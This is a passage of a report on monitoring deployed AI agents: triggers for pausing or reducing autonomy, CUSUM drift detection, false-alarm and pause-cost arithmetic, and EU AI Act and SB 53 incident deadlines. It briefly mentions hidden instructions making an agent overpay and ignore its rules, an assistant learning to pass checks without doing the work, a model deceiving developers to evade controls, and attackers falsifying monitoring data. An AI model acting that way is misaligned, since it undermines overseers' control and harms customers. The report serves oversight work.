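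A set of triggers also needs a default for cases that match none of them. Mavračić's example for a bank's payment agent allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to a known payee. It refers new-payee payments of 1,000 or more to a supervisor and refuses any payment that matches a sanctions list. The printed rules don't cover a low-risk payment of 5,000 to a known payee or one of 500 to a new payee, but they are only a selection, and the full card may cover both. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on how a programmer happened to handle unmatched cases. Refusing or escalating them is the safer default.

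### Six kinds of trigger

Triggers justify different responses because some are stronger evidence of a problem than others. The examples below are invented, and the responses to them are untested judgements.

| Kind | Example at the insurer | What it establishes | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement failure | A test payment above the limit goes through | The barrier did not work this time | Close the route it guarded |
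| Confidence drop | The agent's average confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.85 | Something may have changed | Send uncertain claims to staff and look for the cause |
| Performance or drift threshold | Reworked claims show 3% errors instead of 1% | Decisions have probably become worse | Give the agent less freedom and check more claims |
| Change to the system | The supplier announces a new model | Some earlier evidence may no longer apply | Retest before relying on it |
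| Incident or near miss | A wrong refusal delays a customer's treatment; staff catch a misdirected payment just in time | Harm has occurred, or nearly did | Stop the route if the harm is serious; otherwise find the fault |
| Loss of the monitor or of reviewer capacity | The alert log has been empty since midnight | Nobody knows how the agent is performing | Slow or hold the agent until someone can check it again |

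One event can belong to several kinds. Microsoft learned of the Copilot fault from customers' reports, so the event was both an enforcement failure and an incident. The organisation should then follow whichever rule requires the faster response.

### Failed barriers and falling confidence

Mavračić's hospital example treats a failed barrier very differently from low confidence. It sets rules for an assistant that suggests how urgently a patient needs care. The assistant may propose routine care only if the patient's vital signs are present, its risk score is below 0.6, its confidence is at least 0.8 and there is no red-flag symptom. The case goes to a clinician if confidence is below 0.8, vital signs are missing, there is a red flag, or a patient aged 65 or over has chest pain. The assistant may never issue a diagnosis or a prescription.

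The card's "backout plan", a prepared procedure for undoing a deployment, takes effect if the assistant diagnoses or prescribes on its own, or completes triage without vital signs. Each of these events means that a rule has failed. For example, a case with missing vital signs should go to a clinician, so if the assistant completes triage anyway, the rule didn't run or had no effect. A failed rule casts doubt on the whole deployment, unlike low confidence, which changes what happens to one patient.

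A good argument for this order is that a broken barrier leaves every later case exposed until someone repairs it. If the insurer's payment limit fails at eight in the evening and nobody acts until eight the next morning, an agent working around the clock will handle about 1,000 claims without it. The evidence is also easy to interpret, because the test payment either went through or it didn't. Average confidence, by contrast, might fall merely because customers sent blurred photographs after a storm, and a team that stopped the agent for every such dip would mostly be responding to false alarms.

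When a system is confidently wrong, its confidence scores don't drop. If the triage assistant mistakes a heart attack for indigestion with a confidence of 0.95 and a low risk score, and nobody has recorded a red flag, the case can meet every condition for routine care. The roofers' new prices could likewise leave the insurer's scores unchanged. This is a reason not to rely on confidence scores, but it doesn't justify delaying the response to a drop.

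The order has exceptions, because some barriers work only most of the time. A text filter that catches 99% of harmful messages will miss some on an ordinary day, so a single miss doesn't show that the filter has broken. The team should count the misses and compare them with the expected rate, as it would with any other statistical signal. By contrast, even one failure of a payment limit in ordinary code is unacceptable.

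If a safeguard on a route to serious harm fails its test, Srivastava's default is to escalate, and to stop only if it was the sole barrier. Under R-BED, "Escalate" means that someone with more authority must decide what to do, and that the system can keep running in the meantime, but only within its existing permissions. That is reasonable only if the remaining barrier works independently of the one that failed. Suppose one barrier fails 10% of the time and another 20%. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together 2% of the time. If they share code or passwords, the figure could be as high as 10%. R-BED treats barriers as possibly linked unless a test with both degraded shows otherwise.

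Some confidence drops are also urgent. A low confidence score for one patient needs a response while that patient is waiting. A sudden drop across all cases ten minutes after an update may mean that a data feed has broken. Enforcement failures should therefore take priority over confidence drops only when the barrier is meant to work every time, the possible harm is serious and there is no reliable backup. Otherwise, the size and speed of the change matter more than the type of signal.

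The hospital card sets two targets for the cases it sends to clinicians, both measured over 30 days. The median time until a clinician has taken over and reviewed a case should be 15 minutes, and clinicians should later judge 90% of these referrals warranted. The median can stay at 15 minutes while some patients wait for hours. The hospital could reach 90% by referring fewer doubtful cases, and neither target covers cases the assistant should have referred but didn't. The clinical governance board reviews the monitoring every 14 days, which is soon enough to adjust a threshold but too late to help a waiting patient.

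Mavračić expects some agents to read and enforce their own cards, and also describes gateways outside the agent that allow or block its actions. A hidden instruction that makes the insurer's agent overpay could also make it ignore its card. Only an outside gateway would meet R-BED's requirement that limits not depend on the model.

### Stopping one action and reducing autonomy

ClinGuard separates signals about one action from signals about many. It evaluates the first kind, such as a failed delivery or a missing acknowledgement, as they arrive. For instance, if a nursing home hasn't acknowledged a patient's papers within four hours, the case goes to a case manager. The software tracks trends, such as drift in the inputs or differences between patient groups, over a rolling window, seven days by default. Wu and colleagues let both kinds of signal lower the system's autonomy automatically,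 but only signals about a single action can stop one already under way. A seven-day trend can show that errors are rising but not which of today's actions is wrong.

Autonomy has three levels. At level 0, the assistant drafts work but does not carry it out. At level 1, a person approves each action. At level 2, the assistant may complete defined, low-risk administrative tasks alone. The assistant qualifies for a level separately for each type of task, so a fault in one need not affect the others.

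To detect trends, Wu and colleagues use a cumulative sum, which adds up small departures from normal until the total passes a set limit. Suppose the insurer normally gets 10 appeals a day. Each day it subtracts 11 (the normal 10 plus an allowance of 1) from the number of appeals and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds 8. At 12 appeals a day, the total rises by 1 daily and triggers the alarm on the ninth day. A single day with 18 appeals raises the total only to 7, and normal days then bring it down. The insurer can therefore notice a small, lasting rise without stopping for one bad day.

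ClinGuard's default confidence threshold is 0.9, with 0.95 or more expected for irreversible actions. If staff override its decisions too often, the hospital may loosen the threshold, but only after testing the new value in shadow mode and having clinicians review it. These checks matter because frequent overrides could mean that the threshold is too strict, or that tired staff are dismissing good warnings.

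Wu and colleagues tested parts of the system on a workstation by planting five kinds of fault in proposed actions. It caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in a hospital dataset. In the synthetic records, it caught missing documents least often (56.5%), largely because a catch counted only if the check reacted to the altered case alone, and the unaltered cases also lacked a required form. The emergency shutdown took 0.131 milliseconds, so nearly all of the response time would go to noticing the problem and deciding what to do. No proposed action in these tests reached approval, so the tests can't show how well the system lets good work through. The triggers that lower autonomy have not yet run under live conditions.

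Eide and Holt grade their triggers more finely, in four layers:

| Layer | What sets it off | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A collision, excessive force, or a sudden exit from the robot's permitted area or conditions | Immediate move to a safe state |
| 2 | An extreme deviation in one ability, such as recognising people | Immediate narrowing of permissions, then re-evaluation |
| 3 | Deviations that are large, fast-growing and linked across subsystems | Narrower permissions and re-evaluation, then suspension and finally revocation if the problem persists |
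| 4 | A high weighted score across all measures | More monitoring, a smaller scope or more human oversight |

They explain that failures across several subsystems are rare, so most alarms for them will be false whatever the voting rule. They therefore match unreliable alarms with responses that cause little disruption. They also do not count a single bad test reading until a second reading or a check of its origin confirms it. If the worst reading ever recorded permanently set the robot's permissions, a faulty sensor would eventually restrict a working robot, and nothing would restore its permissions.

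When the surroundings change gradually but the robot doesn't, as in a changed warehouse, Eide and Holt call for recertification or a revision of the permitted conditions, not for narrower permissions, because the old certificate is no longer a valid standard of comparison. That seems too lenient on its own, because the robot would work in conditions it hasn't been tested for until the new tests are complete. The insurer's agent would be in the same position when medical bills replaced lost luggage, and limiting it to luggage during the review would be sensible. The paper sets no thresholds for any layer because Eide and Holt have no operating data.

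### Changes, near misses and lost oversight

Srivastava assigns a default response to each of several events. R-BED's "Remediate" means the organisation doesn't extend the system's operation, but fixes the fault and has someone independent retest it.

| Event | Default response |
|---|---|
| Completed harm on a high-consequence route | Stop pending review |
| Failed test of a safeguard on such a route | Escalate, or Stop if it is the only barrier |
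| Threshold crossed without harm | Escalate to the risk owner; Restrict if it concerns exposure |
| Evidence for a high-consequence claim expired or invalid | No full deployment; Restrict only if a proven control still blocks the route |
| Repeated near misses on one route | Remediate |
| Reviewers or monitors over capacity | Escalate |

Under R-BED, the response to a system change depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence depends on the part that changed. If a test result depends critically on the model, a major model update invalidates it and a minor one requires a retest. If the model is peripheral to the result, even a major update requires only that someone confirm the result still holds. During a retest, Srivastava allows the old evidence to support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but not to support any expansion of what the system may do.

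"Repeated near misses" needs a number before anyone can apply it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists a related unresolved question, whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If the insurer's staff intercept three payments to the same wrong account in one morning, one manager could record three near misses and another could record one. The insurer might count every intercepted payment and require a fix after three in 30 days. That number would be arbitrary, but staff could apply it consistently.

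ClinGuard also stops authorising actions when it can't verify which policy applies, reach the checking layer or write to the audit log. This prevents unchecked actions but, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, makes the hospital depend on the supervisor being available. A failed log server could hold up nursing-home placements for every patient. Eide and Holt add that an attacker could falsify monitoring data to force a dangerous stop, or suppress it to hide a fault. They want redundant monitors that check each other.

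A monitor can stop being useful even while it still works. ClinGuard raises an alarm if its approval rate reaches 100% without a recent policy change, because the assistant may have learned to pass the checks without doing the work properly. But in a mature workflow, nearly every proposal may deserve approval, so Wu and colleagues compare the pattern of decisions with each hospital unit's own baseline.

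When reviewers fall behind, alerting a manager doesn't reduce the queue. If the insurer's agent handled about 1,330 claims a day instead of 2,000, flagged claims would fall from 60 to about 40, which is as many as the team can examine, provided the mix of claims stayed the same. The trigger could make that cut automatically, but staff would have to settle the other 670 claims.

### Legal deadlines and duties to stop

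Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and "evaluate the continuous compliance" of those systems, as Eide and Holt note. Article 73 requires these providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. California's SB 53 has similar deadlines for developers of frontier models. Sidhu and colleagues give the following limits:

| Law | Event | Time allowed for the report |
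|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

Article 73 counts the days from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a fault that nobody notices starts no clock.

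The European deadlines in Article 73 bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed most rules for these systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which set fixed delays, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same 2027 date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still shows 2 August 2026. Because of the delay, the Article 73 deadlines probably have little practical effect before the new dates.

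A deadline applies only if an event meets the definition of a serious incident. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of the terms as vague. The European Commission has opened a consultation on how to interpret them (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

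Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU definition mostly leaves out near misses. SB 53 goes further in one respect. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to evade its controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. These two laws apply to frontier developers, which the insurer is not, and an agent that settles luggage claims may not be high-risk under EU law. A misdirected payment that staff catch in time would probably not have to be reported under any of these laws, so the insurer needs an internal rule for it.

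None of these deadlines is for stopping harm. The insurer's agent settles 30,000 claims in 15 days, and a report to an authority doesn't protect any of those customers. The EU's duty to stop is in Article 26. If an organisation using a high-risk system has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. Article 26 doesn't specify a number of hours, so the organisation has to set its own deadline for stopping, in minutes for something like a failed payment limit. It should also assign the report to someone who isn't containing the fault, so that neither task waits for the other.

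### Who may pause, and what takes over

Eide and Holt distinguish withdrawing a robot's authority from stopping it physically. A robot lifting a patient from bed to wheelchair may lose its authority at once, but if its motors also stop mid-lift, the patient could fall. The AI Act's Article 14 likewise calls for a stop procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state".

Eide and Holt's procedure starts with a reduced mode in which the robot moves more slowly and does only what it must to reach a safe point, such as returning the patient to a supported position. The robot then asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody does so within the time allowed, the robot makes a controlled stop. A collision or a similar emergency may justify cutting the power immediately. The permission to operate must state what qualifications the person needs, how long the robot may wait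 and what happens if nobody is available. Eide and Holt do not specify how long each step should take.

Office software has unsafe stopping points too. If someone cuts off the insurer's agent between sending a payment and recording it, staff may see an open claim and pay it again. A safer pause would block new payments but let the agent record those it has already sent. If the recording itself is faulty, staff would have to compare the claims with the bank's records.

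Pausing should require less authority than resuming. In ARC-2, confirmed breaches reduce a robot's permissions automatically, but a person must approve any expansion. Eide and Holt reason that an organisation can undo an unnecessary restriction, but may not be able to undo the harm from giving a system too much freedom. The insurer could let software block a single payment, let the duty manager pause all payments, and let only the authorising executive resume them. The duty manager shouldn't need permission from the head of claims, who might hesitate because of the backlog.

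If staff can settle 300 claims a day by hand, a three-day pause leaves a backlog of about 5,100 claims, some of them medical bills that customers can't afford to pay. A pause makes sense only if it prevents more harm than it causes. To reduce the harm from the backlog, the insurer should decide in advance which claims staff take first. It could also keep the agent sorting claims if the fault doesn't affect the sorting.

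An automatic fallback can also give staff extra work when they have the least time for it. Slow processing is one of the signs of trouble that can lead ClinGuard to send work back to people, and processing may slow down because the hospital is unusually busy. Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals in which a safety and operations board will oversee the triggers for reduced autonomy and shutdown. That trial could show whether staff can absorb the extra work.

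### Conditions for resuming

An organisation should write the conditions for resuming in advance, when nobody is under pressure from a growing queue. Another reason, from Eide and Holt, is that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have an incentive to avoid detection instead of fixing faults. In their recovery process, a person first confirms every consequential action before the robot carries it out. A period of full human supervision follows, and then an audit of the cause and the repair. A robot that has lost its authorisation altogether must also pass certification again.

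Srivastava requires the organisation to reproduce the failure, contain it, fix it and verify the fix. Where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, someone outside the team that made the fix must verify it. The organisation must also change its evaluation, for instance by adding a test for the failure. Otherwise the same fault could return after the next update and pass the same checks.

Verification may take more tests than people expect. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, testers need 29 trials without a failure. They need 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The insurer could run 299 test payments against its limit in an afternoon, but rehearsing the emergency procedure with staff takes longer. Even if ten out of ten drills succeed, the two-sided 95% interval for the true success rate extends down to about 69%. These figures assume independent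 trials under conditions like those in real use.

A repair can also block legitimate work. Before a changed rule goes live, Wu and colleagues replay stored cases to find actions that it newly allows or blocks. The insurer could do the same with last month's claims, then restart the agent on a small share of new claims while staff confirm each payment.

An organisation will sometimes want to resume before it has met all the conditions. Mavračić's hospital card lets a remote clinic override a rule for 12 hours, with approval from two people and a reference for a follow-up call. Without the time limit, an emergency exception can become normal practice. If the insurer can't find the cause of a fault, clean tests are weaker grounds for resuming, because the fault may depend on a condition that the tests don't reproduce. The insurer could still restart claims for which a control outside the agent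 blocks the route that failed.

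## Calculating check intervals, false alarms and the decision to pause

Most published schedules and triggers come without a calculation of what their intervals, thresholds and deadlines achieve. An organisation can do much of this arithmetic itself if it knows how many cases it handles, how often they go wrong and how soon it learns the right answers. The insurer's agent settles 2,000 claims a day with a normal error rate of 1%, and staff rework 50 of each day's claims, which takes two days. If a bad update raises the error rate to 2%, the agent makes 20 extra wrong settlements a day until someone acts.

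### Exposure when the first check finds the fault

Exposure here means the number of extra wrong settlements between the start of the fault and the response. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, it waits half an interval on average for the next one. So:

average exposure = extra errors per day × (interval ÷ 2 + label delay + response time)

The label delay is two days. Suppose the response takes one day.

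| Interval between checks | Average days until the response | Average exposure | The same with a 30-day label delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly (30 days) | 15 + 2 + 1 = 18 | 360 | 920 |
| Weekly | 3.5 + 2 + 1 = 6.5 | 130 | 690 |
| Daily | 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5 | 70 | 630 |
| Continuous | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 60 | 620 |

Moving from monthly to weekly checks prevents 230 wrong settlements, but moving from daily to continuous checks prevents only 10. No check can find a wrong decision before staff have reworked the claim, so checking faster than the labels arrive mostly means rereading the same labels. With daily checks, the insurer would gain more by responding within an hour instead of a day, which prevents 19 wrong settlements. These figures are averages, but a fault that begins just after a monthly check runs for 33 days and causes 660 wrong settlements.

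The interval matters far more when a fault can be detected without labels. Suppose the agent mistakenly pays 20 customers twice each day, the duplicate payments appear in the payment record at once, and engineers can respond within an hour. On average, the fault then affects about 300 customers with monthly checks, 11 with daily checks and 1 with hourly checks.

Some researchers try to avoid waiting for labels by estimating performance without them. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) measure how much a set of predictive models disagree with one another, and report few false alarms when the data shift without harming performance. Such estimates are weakest under concept drift. Solozobov notes that one widely used method, which infers accuracy from a model's own confidence, typically overestimates performance when concept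 drift occurs.

The insurer could also choose more carefully which claims to label. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates a gradual decline in performance without labels, then requests labels where that estimate is most uncertain. If staff chose their 50 claims this way, the share they found wrong would no longer estimate the overall error rate, so the insurer should keep part of the sample random.

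### Why the first check usually misses the fault

The table assumes that staff recognise the fault at the first check with relevant labels. This is unrealistic when the error rate rises from 1% to 2%. In 50 claims, staff would find an average of 0.5 errors on a normal day and one on a faulty day. If they raised an alarm at three or more errors, they would do so on 1.4% of normal days and only 7.8% of faulty ones. Raising it at one or more errors would cause false alarms on 39% of normal days.

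The number of claims they need depends on how often they are willing to be wrong. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of an alarm when the rate is still 1%, and want an 80% chance of an alarm when it is 2%. With p0 for the normal rate and p1 for the faulty one, the usual approximation is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 × √(p1(1 − p1))) ÷ (p1 − p0)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For the insurer, n = [(0.1637 + 0.1178) ÷ 0.01]², or about 790 claims, which takes 16 days at 50 a day.

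Errors come in whole numbers, so the real test can't meet both targets exactly. In 800 claims, staff expect 8 errors normally and 16 with the fault. An alarm set at 13 errors has about a 6% chance of going off when there is no fault and an 81% chance of catching the fault. Raising the threshold to 14 lowers these chances to about 3% and 73%.

| Faulty error rate | Claims to rework | Days at 50 a day | Extra wrong settlements in that time |
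|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,830 | 57 | 570 |
| 2% | 790 | 16 | 320 |
| 5% | 75 | 1.5 | 120 |

The smaller faults do more damage before anyone can recognise them, because halving the size of a fault halves the daily harm but roughly quadruples the number of claims needed to detect it. The insurer can shorten the wait by reworking more claims, but not by looking at the same 50 results more often. At 200 claims a day, it would reach 790 in four days.

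Pooling means judging several days' results together. A week's sample has 350 claims, with 3.5 expected errors normally and 7 with the fault. An alarm at eight errors goes off in about 3% of normal weeks and 40% of faulty ones, which is much better than the daily test. *State of the AI*, an account of a monitoring programme for radiology software, reports that weekly monitoring finds trends that are hard to detect from day to day. But a fixed week can split the evidence of a fault between two samples. If the fault starts on a Thursday, the first week's sample includes three days of normal results.

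### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A cumulative sum (CUSUM), the method ClinGuard uses to detect trends, avoids fixed windows. It works for single claims as well as for daily counts. On a conventional control chart, as SAS's *XCHART Statement* explains, each point uses one sample, while a CUSUM point uses all the samples so far. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, give the version for yes-or-no results:

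C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is 1 if claim t was wrong and 0 if it was right. The constant k lies between the two error rates and equals ln[(1 − p0) ÷ (1 − p1)] ÷ ln[p1(1 − p0) ÷ (p0(1 − p1))]. For p0 = 1% and p1 = 2%, k is 0.01015 ÷ 0.7033, or 0.0144. A wrong claim raises the total by 0.986 and a right one lowers it by 0.0144, so about 68 right claims cancel one wrong claim.

For each day of 50 claims, the total rises by the number of errors and falls by 0.72. On a normal day, the expected number of errors is 0.5, so the expected change is 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22 and the total stays near zero. With the fault, the expected number of errors is 1, so the expected change is 1 − 0.72 = +0.28 and the total climbs towards the alarm limit.

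A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a fault. The following approximations for the insurer assume that errors are independent and that the total is zero when the fault begins. Exposure again includes two days for labels and one for the response.

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average delay | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
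| 4 | 105 days | 97% | 11 days | 270 |
| 5 | 230 days | 79% | 14 days | 340 |
| 6 | 490 days | 52% | 18 days | 410 |
| 10 | 24 years | 4% | 32 days | 700 |

The limit of 5 compares well with a fixed test. If the insurer examined each block of 16 days separately and raised an alarm at 13 errors, false alarms would come about every 250 days. The insurer would take about 19 days to recognise a fault that started at a random point in a block, compared with 14 days using CUSUM. Even so, an exposure of 340 is nearly five times the 70 that the simple formula gave for daily checks.

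Reworking more claims each day can shorten the delay in detecting a fault without making false alarms more frequent. If staff reworked 200 claims a day and the insurer raised the limit to 7, false alarms would still be about 250 days apart, but the delay would fall to about five days and the exposure to about 170. Whether that is worth reworking 150 more claims a day depends on how often such faults occur.

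*Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (Butt, 2026) cites a proof that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same average time between false alarms. The proof requires the error rates before and after the change to be known, and the insurer has to estimate them. Ross and colleagues simulated the effect of a wrong estimate. When a failure rate rose from 10% to 20%, a correctly tuned CUSUM needed 43.7 observations on average to raise an alarm. One tuned for a rise from 20% to 30% needed 497, because it was set up with 20% as the normal rate.

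The insurer could easily make the same mistake. Ten errors in 1,000 reworked claims, which is 20 days' work, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Ross and colleagues propose a method that keeps updating its estimate of the normal rate as observations come in. In their simulations of the same rise, the method took 55.6 observations to detect it when it came after 300 observations, but 163.2 when it came after only 50. A new system should therefore have a long starting period, and it should be closely supervised during that time because a fault in the first weeks may become part of the baseline.

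The mix of cases can also change even when the system has no fault. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on radiology software, adjusted its CUSUM for patients' age and sex before comparing the share of positive findings with the expected share. The insurer could adjust for the type of claim, so that a rise in claims after a hailstorm would not be mistaken for a fault. *FAMOS* acknowledges that a short list of adjustments may miss other differences between cases.

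### Choosing a limit for false alarms

A claim that a monitor rarely raises false alarms can mean several things. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a review, distinguishes a minimum average time between false alarms, a maximum chance of one within a set period, and a maximum chance of one over the whole life of the monitor. A CUSUM that averages 230 days between false alarms still has a 79% chance of raising at least one in a year.

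A practical way to set an alarm limit is to simulate the system running normally and choose the limit from the results. The manual *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* does this for a hospital with one operation a day, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm over a year. The software simulates 200 hospitals by default, which leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points around a 5% rate, so a careful user should simulate more.

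*KAISEN* (2026) found the same trade-off in clinical risk models, using data from medical records. It introduced a shift in 48 runs covering 16 diseases. Raising the CUSUM limit from 4 to 8 standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but CUSUM then detected the shift in 38 runs instead of 41. For the shifts it detected, the average delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring windows. All 59 false alarms at the lower limit came from 11 runs, so an organisation with many monitors may find that a few produce most of the false alarms and need recalibrating separately.

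### What a clean record can prove

The number of clean tests needed to verify a repair follows from a general formula. After n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most p, where:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After a day with 50 correct claims, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%. If the insurer's agent had that error rate, nearly six times its usual one, it would still have a 5% chance of processing all 50 claims correctly. If its error rate had doubled to 2%, the chance would be 36%.

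Random samples are even worse at catching rare, serious failures. If the agent sends one customer's medical details to another in 1 of every 10,000 claims, then at 2,000 claims a day it does so about six times a month. The 1,500 claims that staff rework in a month have only a 14% chance of including one of these errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, staff would have to rework about 30,000 claims without finding one, which would take 600 days. A filter that examines every outgoing letter is a better safeguard against this kind of error.

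Repeated trials can also add less information than the formula implies. The insurer learns little more from three hundred copies of the same test payment than from one, because whatever makes the first copy pass or fail probably affects the rest.

### How many alarms are real

An organisation that monitors many figures will get false alarms even if each monitor is good. Suppose the insurer checks 20 independent figures daily, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. It can expect 20 × 365 × 0.01 = 73 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, so staff would face at least one on about 66 days a year.

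If the figures are related, the total of 73 stays the same but the alarms bunch together. If all 20 figures always moved together, the insurer would get 20 alarms at once on three or four days a year. Staff might take 20 simultaneous alarms as overwhelming evidence, though they would be no more evidence than a single alarm.

Requiring a second threshold crossing the next day would cut the 73 false alarms a year to about 0.7, provided that chance crossings on successive days are unrelated. It would also delay alarms by a day and miss some real faults. Those drawbacks are acceptable for a figure such as letter length but not for a breach of the payment limit.

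How much to trust an alarm also depends on how common faults are. Suppose 1 day in 100 has a real fault, and a detector catches 90% of faults but goes off on 5% of normal days. Over 1,000 days, it will on average catch 9 of the 10 faults and raise 49.5 false alarms on the 990 normal days. Only 9 of the 58.5 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
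|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The detector catches every fault | 17% |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 1% of normal days | 48% |
| Faults occur on 1 day in 10 instead of 1 in 100 | 67% |

A more sensitive detector would barely improve the result. Reducing false alarms would help much more, and so would using the detector when faults are more likely. Faults may be more likely the day after a model update, so the same alarm can justify a pause then but only an inquiry on an ordinary day.

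The sample of reworked claims needs the same treatment. Butt gives a formula that combines the error count with the prior probability of a fault, meaning its probability before anyone looked. If staff find 16 errors in 800 claims, this is about 23 times as likely at a 2% error rate as at 1%. With a prior of 1%, the probability of a fault is still only 19%. With a prior of 20%, perhaps because the supplier has just changed the model, it rises to 85%. The prior is partly a judgement, but without it staff would treat both situations alike.

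### When a pause is worth its cost

Let q be the probability that the fault is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of pausing. If the agent keeps running, the expected preventable harm is q × H. If the insurer pauses it, the insurer pays C whether or not there was a fault. On average, a pause is therefore better when:

q × H > C, or equivalently q > C ÷ H

Suppose each wrong settlement costs the customer and the insurer a combined $500, and each day a claim waits costs $2. A one-day pause would prevent 20 wrong settlements, so H is $10,000. Staff can settle 300 claims by hand, which leaves 1,700 waiting, so C is $3,400. The insurer should pause if the probability of a fault is above 34%.

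| Case | Harm prevented in a day, if the fault is real | Cost of a one-day pause | Pause if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10,000 | $3,400 | 34% |
| Waiting costs $10 per claim instead of $2 | $10,000 | $17,000 | Never |
| The fault adds 100 wrong settlements a day | $50,000 | $3,400 | 6.8% |
| A pause would prevent $1 million of harm | $1,000,000 | $3,400 | 0.34% |

An alarm that is right 15% of the time justifies a pause in the last two cases but not in the first. In the second case, stopping the agent for a day would not be justified even if the insurer were certain there was a fault, so the insurer would have to look for a cheaper remedy.

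Investigating further is often the cheaper remedy. Suppose two hours of checking costs $200 and reliably shows whether the fault is real. In the original example, pausing immediately loses about $1,860 on average compared with doing nothing, while checking first and pausing for the rest of the day only if the fault is real gains about $730. This agrees with Eide and Holt's advice to match unreliable alarms with responses that cause little disruption. Checking first works only if the harm during those two hours is tolerable.

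Each day of the pause costs more than the last because the backlog grows. On the third day 5,100 claims are waiting, which costs $10,200 for that day, while pausing for that day prevents only $10,000 of harm. So the insurer should not extend the pause into a third day, even if it is sure of the fault, unless it can bring in more staff or let the agent settle simple claims. For the three days together, the threshold is 68%, twice the threshold for one day.

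Pausing only the affected part of a system can lower the threshold for acting on an alarm. If 200 of the day's claims are medical bills and the alarm concerns only those, the insurer can give them to the staff who settle 300 claims a day by hand. Hardly anyone waits, so even a weak alarm justifies the partial pause.

Irreversible harm is harder to put into the inequality. In the table's last case, the threshold of 0.34% is lower than the 1% chance of a fault on an ordinary day. By the same arithmetic, the insurer shouldn't run the agent on that route, with or without an alarm, until a reliable block has reduced the possible harm. When the calculated threshold is below the normal fault rate, a better alarm solves the problem only if the chance of a fault while the alarm is silent is below the threshold.

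Some of these harms also cannot defensibly be given a monetary value. Srivastava refuses to convert non-monetary harms into money to add them to financial ones, and holds that a small expected loss never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. R-BED sorts an agent's actions into four classes: no external effect, automatically reversible, reversible only with effort or compensation, and irreversible. The organisation chooses a class, and a person must approve every action in that class or a less reversible one. The insurer could recover most mistaken payments with some effort, but a wrongful refusal that makes a patient miss an operation might be irreversible, so a person should approve any refusal that could do this, whatever the result of the inequality.

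### Detection, intervention and containment

The exposure formula covers a fault that persists. For a single failure, such as one wrong refusal, Srivastava proposes a different model with three probabilities: d, that someone or something detects the failure; t, that intervention follows in time after detection; and c, that a timely intervention contains the failure. The chance of all three is d × t × c, so under this model monitoring reduces the harm from such failures to 1 − dtc of what it would otherwise be.

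Srivastava's invented ranges are 0.7 to 0.9 for detection and 0.6 to 0.8 for each of the other two factors, which puts dtc between 0.252 and 0.576. Between 42% and 75% of the harm would remain, even though each step works more often than not. Detection prevents no harm if nobody can intervene in time. At the top of those ranges, perfect detection would raise dtc from 0.576 to 0.64, while perfectly timely intervention would raise it to 0.72.

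The insurer's daily sample does badly by this measure. Staff rework 50 of 2,000 claims, so they can detect at most 2.5% of individual errors, and dtc can't exceed 0.025. The sample protects very few of the customers whose claims go wrong, but it is useful for revealing a persistent fault that would go on to affect others.

Multiplying the three probabilities is sound as long as each one is conditional on the step before it. Treating harm as falling by the same proportion takes five further assumptions, and each can fail:

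- Monitoring changes neither how often failures happen nor how severe the resulting harm is. If claims handlers become careless because they trust the monitor, it does.
- A contained failure causes no harm. A refusal that staff reverse after two days may already have delayed treatment.
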